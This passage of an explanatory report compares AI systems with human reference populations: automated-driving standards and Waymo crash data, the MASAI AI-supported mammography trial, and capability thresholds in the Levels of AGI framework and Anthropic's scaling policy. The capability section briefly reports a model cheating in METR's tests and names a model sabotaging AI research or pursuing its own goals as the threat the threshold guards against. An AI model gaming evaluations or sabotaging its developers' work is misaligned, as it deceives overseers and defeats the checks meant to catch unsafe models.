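The time to collision is the gap divided by the speed difference, measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.9 metres wide, the tyre reaches that point 1.1 seconds after the drift begins. At that moment, the time to collision is 1.78 seconds in the first case and 1.08 seconds in the second.

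| Gap at the threshold | Model 1 | Model 2 | Formula in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Avoids the crash | Avoids the crash | System must avoid it |
| 18 m | Crashes | Avoids the crash | No absolute duty |

The annex allows guidance from either model, so a manufacturer whose system crashes in the 18-metre case could cite the model in which a competent and careful driver also crashes.

### Comparing the models with real near-crashes

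*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 cut-ins in which real drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. The recordings came from an American project that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers reconstructed each event and replaced the driver's braking with each model's. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

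Model 1 braked later than the person in 27 of the 34 events where it braked, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. Model 1 always waits until the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways and then takes the same time to react, however fast the sideways movement is.

Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one event, it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues consider it overly sensitive. If an automated car has to match a driver who reacts to every small movement in the next lane, it may fail the test because of crashes that no person could have avoided.

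The comparison slightly favours the human drivers because the researchers left out events that ended in crashes, though only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original data did. The volunteers were fairly young, with two-thirds of the sample under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that they were more careful than average. A careful driver should therefore have braked earlier than they did. Model 1 braked later than the volunteers, which is good evidence that it is too lenient for fast cut-ins.

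### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has developed its own reference drivers. The established one, NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), estimates when a sober driver who is already looking at the danger might react. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, for Reference Driver, which also simulates the driver's choice to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo developed ReD with Delft University of Technology, and *Nature Communications* published the research.

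Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works.

1. The simulated driver judges distance and speed from how big the other car looks and how fast its image grows. It can't see very slow growth, so it may miss the start of braking far ahead.
2. It imagines many paths the other car could take, and at first favours those that follow the rules of the road.
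3. It compares what is happening with what it expected and wanted. The mismatch, which the researchers call surprise, builds up over time.
4. When enough surprise has built up, the driver drops its plan, considers a limited number of new ones and picks the best. A good plan avoids a collision, or at least softens it, without leaving the lane or braking harder than necessary.

In one simulation, the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, another 0.6 to abandon its plan and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake, a total of 1.4 seconds. Unlike the fixed delays in Regulation 157, this reaction time varies with the situation, as it does in people.

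The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without further changes. In one of the first two, an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane. When the car came at a medium angle, most of the people in a British driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

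The second version drives better than the first, though it matches those people less closely. Which of them counts as "competent and careful" depends on how much we decide to demand of a driver, and no experiment can settle that. Waymo currently makes that decision for its own cars, and four of the study's seven researchers work there. Other researchers can at least examine the method, since Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use.

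| Reference driver | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Regulation 157, model 1 | An attentive driver with fixed delays who only brakes |
| Regulation 157, model 2 | A driver who anticipates trouble and brakes early |
| NIEON | A sober driver who is already watching the danger |
| ReD | An attentive driver who can also swerve, fitted to people in simulators and on real roads |

All four depend on where the simulation begins. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and estimated, using its model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is evidence that the car reacted well, but a careful driver might have been driving slower than 17 mph past parked cars outside a school. ReD can also model drivers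 who slow down before any conflict arises, so Waymo could use it to examine this.

### Crash rates on the road

Crash statistics use a different reference population, which is everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared this population with Waymo's driverless cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.

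American companies had to report nearly every contact between an automated car and anything else, while human drivers mainly report the more serious crashes. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. Of 372 crashes involving Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, they counted 64 as crashes that person would have reported, including 39 they rated only a "maybe".

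| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco, where people crash less. If human drivers had divided their miles between the cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower.

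Austin is an exception based on two crashes. At Waymo's overall rate, there would be about a 16% chance of two or more crashes in the few miles driven there, so the Austin figure doesn't show whether the cars drive worse there than elsewhere.

### Under-reporting, road types and empty cars

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would have reported. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they excluded, or 45%, should have been counted. That seems unlikely, because the police were involved in only 16% of the crashes they excluded for automated cars in general. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes should have been counted, its rate would be about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

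Under-reporting by human drivers probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison. An earlier study that Teoh and colleagues cite found that American drivers didn't report more than half of all their crashes to the police in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries. A reasonable person would presumably have reported some of those crashes.

Road types are harder to account for. The researchers left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. But 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. The researchers couldn't correct for this difference because nobody publishes mileage broken down by speed limit. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other places outside Waymo's area.

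Slow streets affect the comparison of injuries most. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but low speeds make injuries less likely whoever is driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That benefits the public, but it doesn't show better driving.

The study provides weaker evidence about particular dangers. Waymo cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, but that estimate is based on two crashes. They had three crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above that of human drivers, but the margin of error runs from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

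Waymo's own comparison gives more weight to serious crashes, which people rarely fail to report. Over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. No other company publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a comparable rate. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require companies to publish their mileage by month and place.

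### Average drivers and careful drivers

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and notes that people can be impaired or drowsy. British law sets a higher standard, because its careful and competent driver is neither impaired nor drowsy.

The study's confidence interval puts Waymo's rate between 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues didn't measure careful drivers separately, so any comparison with them depends on an assumed rate. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, their rate is about 2.0 and Waymo does better. If they crash 75% less often, their rate is about 1.0, and the study can't show that Waymo matches it.

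Careful driving can reduce crashes only so far, because other people cause many of them. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause of only 10 of its 64 crashes. This makes it plausible that Waymo meets the stricter standard. To test this properly, researchers would need crash rates for sober, attentive drivers on the same streets.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

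Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes during the study's 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's mileage would average 1.1 fatal crashes and have a 33% chance of none, so the absence of fatal crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human one.

The general calculation is short. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, then

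chance of none in *m* miles = exp(−*rm*)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs enough miles that a fleet with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of a record that good. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *m* = ln(20) / *r*, or about 3/*r*. For a rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, roughly the American figure for all roads, the tester needs about 300 million miles without a death, or more miles if any deaths occur.

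| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 5 | 1.05 billion |

At Waymo's 2024 pace of about 40 million miles a year in these cities, the miles in the first row would take seven and a half years to drive, though its fleet has grown since. A small advantage would take much longer to show. A fleet whose true rate was 20% below the human rate would need about 5.4 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing any improvement at this level of confidence.

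The formula also assumes that the driver stays the same. A company will change its software many times in 300 million miles, and a safe record with old versions doesn't guarantee that the newest one is safe. Regulators can't wait for conclusive data on deaths, so they have to rely on injuries, simulations and individual incidents.

### Failures that the averages miss

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving to pull over, and dragged her about six metres.

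A careful human driver might also have hit the pedestrian, since she landed in front of the car with almost no warning. But hardly anyone who had just hit a pedestrian would drive on without checking where she was. Regulation 157 requires a system to respond to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise. However, its two reference drivers only determine whether a crash was preventable, so they can't be used to test what a car does afterwards.

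In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. American drivers must stop when a bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Human drivers break this rule too, millions of times a year according to surveys of bus drivers. It is less common for a sober driver who knows the rule to keep breaking it after a warning, but some of the Austin violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

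On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops and had passed thousands of them that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and a sudden rise in these requests caused delays.

The Cruise case counts as one crash in crash statistics, and passing a bus or blocking a street doesn't count unless somebody gets hit. Averages are also a poor guide to failures that many cars share. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of stalling on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, about ten cars stall each day, and traffic flows around them. If the stalls all share one cause, all 1,000 cars stall together on about one day in 100. The average is the same, but ambulances may not get through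 on that day. As with the Go programs, a system can be competent on average and still fail seriously in unusual conditions, and here the whole fleet meets those conditions at once.

### How regulators responded

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the dragging. The department said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later penalised Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in 2024.

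The federal agency also opened an investigation into the school bus incidents in October 2025, and Waymo recalled its software that December, which meant updating every car. After the power cut, California's Public Utilities Commission looked into the stalled cars, and Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages.

These authorities were right not to wait for a crash rate. If one Waymo car drives past a school bus, every car with the same software might do it in the same situation, whereas a human driver's violation is evidence only about that driver. One software update can also correct thousands of cars, but the later cases in Austin show that somebody has to check whether the update worked. The school district could check because its buses have cameras. Federal crash reports would not have revealed the problem, since the cars didn't hit anyone.

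### What remote assistance can catch

When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation confidently, it sends remote staff a question, such as whether a road is closed, along with views from the car's cameras. The staff answer or suggest a route, and the car carries on driving itself. They don't normally steer it. This spares them hours of watching for rare events, a task operators do badly when they only monitor. But it means they see only the situations the software flags as difficult.

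Remote assistance therefore works best when a car has stopped safely, has detected that it is stuck and can wait. It is little help in an emergency. The reference driver in Regulation 157 begins braking 1.15 seconds after noticing a danger, and a remote worker would need longer than that just to understand the scene. Remote assistance also can't correct errors the car doesn't detect, such as misreading a bus's flashing lights or missing a person underneath the car, because these errors don't trigger a request for help.

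The number of requests also matters. Suppose 2,000 cars share 50 remote workers, and each request takes 30 seconds. If every car sends one request an hour, the workers are busy a third of the time. If a power cut raises this to six requests an hour, the workload would be twice what they can handle, and the queue would grow by 6,000 requests every hour. An operator that planned its staffing around an average day would not anticipate this backlog.

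A company could measure several of these limits before they cause trouble. It could mix recorded scenes with known answers, such as a stopped school bus, into the ordinary requests and measure the staff's error rate and response time. It could simulate a citywide power cut to see how quickly the queue grows. To find cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't, the company would need people to review a random sample of journeys, including those in which the car reported no difficulty.

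## Breast screening: who checks when a machine reads the image

Breast screening programmes X-ray healthy women every few years to find cancers before they cause symptoms. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 to 24 months. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), so a second expert checks the first. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and programmes would like software to take over some of the reading.

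A difficult case goes to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide it together. The programme then either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, which may include a biopsy. The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a review which found that two readers detect 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

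### How programmes score a reader

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a Swedish trial that began in 2021. In its control group, radiologists read the mammograms of 52,872 women without AI. They recalled 1,027 women and found cancer in 262 of them. Another 93 women had an interval cancer, which is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Three measures summarise this record:

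- **Sensitivity** is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the screening found. Here it was 262 / (262 + 93), or 74%.
- **Specificity** is the share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared. They recalled 765 of about 52,500 such women, so it was 98.5%.
- **Recall rate** is the share of all women whom the readers recalled, here 1.9%.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other, because a reader who recalled everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% and one who recalled nobody would have a specificity of 100%. Not all interval cancers result from reading mistakes. In the studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

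### What "as good as a radiologist" means

The claim that software is as good as a radiologist usually comes from a reader study. Researchers collect old mammograms from women whose later health they know, then have radiologists and the software read the same images. If the software finds as many cancers at the same specificity, it matches those radiologists, who are the reference population. Lång and colleagues report that AI was as accurate as radiologists, or more accurate, in such retrospective studies.

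Reader studies can include a much higher proportion of women with cancer than routine screening does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of images in which half the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in real screening. Radiologists who expect half the women to have cancer may recall women more readily than they do at work.

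Equal scores also don't show which cancers radiologists and the software each miss. In earlier studies, the software used in MASAI gave its highest risk score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening and to 45% of interval cancers. The table applies those percentages to 100 cancers, of which radiologists find 74.

| | Radiologists find it | Radiologists don't | Total |
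|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk score | 65 | 12 | 77 |
| Lower risk score | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The totals of 77 and 74 are nearly equal, but 21 of the cancers appear on only one of the two lists. The comparison favors the software, because about a tenth of all women get its highest score, roughly five times as many as the Swedish radiologists recalled.

Software can also give a correct warning for the wrong reason. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers from screening with three-dimensional mammography. The AI had marked the cancer's true site in 16 cases and somewhere else in 11. A test that checks only whether the AI flagged the woman would count all 27 as successes, although a radiologist who followed the mark in those 11 cases would have looked in the wrong place.

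### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four Swedish sites entered the trial. After each mammogram, a computer assigned the woman at random to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group's mammograms to read.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and the radiologists followed these rules:

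1. One radiologist reads a mammogram with a score of 1 to 9.
2. Two radiologists read a mammogram with a score of 10.
3. They recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the image without the marks.

A radiologist always made the final decision. The first rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

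| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings, with only seven more false positives. If radiologists read 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, they saved about 970 hours.

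The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with AI. Its designers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly met the standard. Chance could easily produce the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so the trial doesn't establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's announcement.

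The gain in detection is also hard to interpret. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the other 65 would have been found later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis. Treating such a cancer is a harm of screening, yet the cancer counts towards sensitivity like any other. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

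The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Each group had three cases of the low-grade, non-invasive cancer that most often leads to it. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, including more of the aggressive "triple-negative" type (16 compared with 6). But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. The next screening rounds should show whether finding them early prevents advanced cancers.

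AI didn't raise detection of every type of cancer. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it. Chance could explain the difference, but lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, so screening programmes should keep counting them separately.

### Assigning readers by risk

MASAI's designers let the estimated risk of each case determine how many radiologists read it. The program's rank among radiologists played no part in that rule, although the designers could have argued that software which reads as well as a radiologist can replace one of the two radiologists for every woman. The table shows the result for women in the AI group of the 2023 safety analysis, which covered about 80,000 women across both groups.

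| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers detected | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist read only 7% of the mammograms, but those contained 85% of the cancers the group's screening found. In the studies of easy questions, the difficulty people expected did not reliably predict a language model's errors. Transpara's developers, by contrast, trained it on mammograms with biopsy results, so its score estimates how likely the woman is to have cancer.

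The score has its own reference population, which consists of mammograms instead of people. The developers set it so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but in Sweden only 7.2% got a 10. A programme that adopts the method therefore has to check the score on the women it screens.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the software's estimate determines how closely people check the software. If it gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the image, and that radiologist sees the low score. The six cancers in the lowest-risk group are only the ones a radiologist caught despite the score. To find out how many were missed, a screening programme also has to count interval cancers by risk score.

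### When the machine's suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

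| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, the most and least experienced groups would score 81.6% and 78.5% overall. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could barely distinguish the two groups, although the most experienced group catches more than twice as many of the AI's errors.

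These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment on scans of brain arteries, includes readings made without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as clearly free of aneurysms without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 scans in both cases.

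In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious, so radiologists might put even more trust in a system that is rarely wrong. On the other hand, no patient's health depended on their answers.

Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias in MASAI, because false positives didn't increase. The radiologists didn't follow the software blindly, recalling only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. But false positives reveal only one kind of automation bias. If a radiologist dismisses a cancer because of its low score, the result is an interval cancer instead. The interval cancer results make a large effect of this kind unlikely during the trial, though Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow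 over time.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI were better than AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

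The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from the same group of researchers illustrate this. In recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

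Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations studied. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling a program that is usually right.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options, and choosing whether to recall or clear a woman is a decision of this kind. They gained 0.19 on creating content such as text or images, though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on Dratsch's recommendation to display confidence levels as a safeguard against automation bias.

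Some pairings may still succeed despite the average loss. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and varied widely, and many used online workers rather than specialists. Only three assigned some parts of the task to people and others to AI in advance. MASAI's risk rule is closer to those three than to the usual design, because it determines whether a second radiologist will read an image before anyone has read it.

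### Trials that remove a reader

Hernström and colleagues describe two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist with AI detected 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. A much larger trial in the United Kingdom will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). Despite the title, the trial is still testing whether software can replace the second reader, and the first is still human.

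Other researchers have added AI without removing any human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' first readings from automation bias but does not reduce their workload.

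In all of these designs, a radiologist reads each mammogram before it is cleared. Transpara has regulatory clearance in the United States and Europe, but permission to sell the software doesn't settle whether a screening programme may use it alone. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the final decision with a radiologist meets established legal requirements, whereas the legal and ethical position of AI as the only reader is uncertain. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

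### Whether to keep a less accurate reader

If software becomes clearly more accurate than the radiologist who checks it, the findings on fake hotel reviews and radiologists' tendency to follow wrong suggestions are both reasons to remove the radiologist. The work is also tedious, and there are too few people to do it.

The best reason to keep the radiologist is that a less accurate reader can still find cancers that a more accurate one misses. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI make systematically different errors, and that adding even one person to a group of AI models substantially improved the group's diagnoses. The research used written cases, so it is only indirect evidence about mammograms.

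Radiologists in MASAI also distinguished between women with the same risk score. Of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, about one in 14 had a cancer that screening detected. Radiologists recalled 416 of these women, and half of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 2,875 would have meant nearly seven times as many recalls. In the full AI group, about 15% of recalls were for symptoms women reported, such as a lump, which the software doesn't take into account.

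The argument for a human reader is much weaker for low-risk mammograms. Radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group, and found six cancers. At 50 mammograms an hour, that is roughly 100 hours of reading per cancer. In ordinary screening, the second reader finds an extra cancer about every 45 hours, and some programmes already struggle to staff that second reading. If a programme wanted to try reading without a human, it would do best to start with the low-risk mammograms, though it would have to justify the cancers it expected to miss.

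The programme would also lose a way of noticing when the software goes wrong, for example after an update or a change of X-ray machine. Having people read a random sample would be a weak replacement, because 5,000 low-risk mammograms contain only about one cancer that a radiologist would find. The programme could learn more by regularly running the software on old mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer.

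The same images can test the radiologists. A programme could slip a few old mammograms with visible cancers into the ordinary worklist, display a falsely low risk score beside them, and count how many cancers the radiologists catch. It should also show the images without a score to other radiologists, since otherwise it can't tell whether a cancer was missed because of the score or because the image was difficult. The test images have to be rare, because radiologists who come to expect cancer among the low scores will read more carefully.

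## Safety thresholds defined by human jobs and skill levels

A screening programme can compare software with radiologists at the one job the software will do. Developers of general-purpose models can't test every job, but they still have to decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of these capability thresholds in terms of human roles, such as an entry-level researcher.

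### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, replaced that single threshold with a series of grades called Levels of AGI. Above the lowest grade, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. Morris and colleagues also list the degree of autonomy they think each grade is likely to "unlock" for a general system.

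| Grade | Performance on most tasks | Autonomy it is likely to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Consultant: does substantial work when a person asks |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Expert: leads the work while people guide it |
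| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Agent: works fully autonomously |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Agent: works fully autonomously |

*Levels of AGI* graded ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging in September 2023, because the models wrote short essays competently but were worse at most other tasks. It offered no test for assigning the grades, and did not settle which tasks a test should include or how many a system must pass. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call the choice of tasks the central unresolved problem and doubt that comparisons with people can capture every kind of intelligence.

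Morris and colleagues say that a higher grade makes more autonomy possible, but that designers may still choose less. This still assumes that a system with a higher percentile needs less supervision. A percentile is a norm-referenced score, so it ranks the system against people and doesn't measure how often it fails. Suppose the best tenth of accountants detect 60% of a certain kind of fraud. A system that matches them is rated Expert but still misses 40%. If ordinary clerks copy addresses correctly 99.9% of the time, a system rated only Competent at that task is much safer to leave unsupervised.

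The pairing also depends on rare failures being unimportant. Morris and colleagues argue that if a system passes most of a broad and growing set of tests, any failures that testers haven't found will be too unusual to matter in practice. KataGo is a reason to doubt this, since it outranked every professional Go player and then lost to an amateur who knew how to exploit a weakness in its play.

Morris and colleagues state that a fully autonomous agent has to behave as people intend without constant oversight and know when to consult them. A high rank on other tasks does not guarantee either ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was highly capable but cheated in METR's tests.

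### Jobs and skill levels as triggers

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised stronger safeguards once a model reached any of four capability thresholds. Two concerned AI research and development (R&D), and two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Protect the model from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain in writing how it has reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |
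| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress so that one year brings two years' worth | Protect the model at least from theft by states, and write a similar explanation |
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to make or use such weapons | Protect the model from non-state theft and from misuse |
| CBRN-4 | Raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class state weapons team | Adopt stronger protections, which Anthropic had yet to specify |

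AI R&D-4 is defined by a job the model could take over, while AI R&D-5 and the weapons thresholds are defined by the effects of people using the model. The weapons thresholds also use human skill levels to describe who receives the help and, for CBRN-4, what level they reach with it.

OpenAI has used a similar series of roles: research assistant, "automated research intern" and automated researcher. Like other job levels, these form an ordinal scale. In ordinary use, the titles also imply different levels of supervision, because an intern works on problems that someone else has chosen, while a researcher is expected to choose some of them.

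A job title is a sensible starting point for a safety policy. Anthropic's managers know what junior researchers do and what access they need. The title also relates to Anthropic's main worry at AI R&D-4, which was that a model working inside the company could sabotage its research.

### Testing for an entry-level researcher

At first, Anthropic didn't have to test whether a model could do the whole job. Version 2.2 allowed it to rule out both research thresholds if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. But by late 2025, METR's time horizons for Anthropic's models had reached this range, and passing such tasks doesn't establish whether a model can do the whole job.

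For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box.
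- The survey told employees that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question.

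The follow-up could only move the result in one direction, because the company would not have contacted anyone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" by mistake.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, so it deserves credit for allowing such a critical one to appear.

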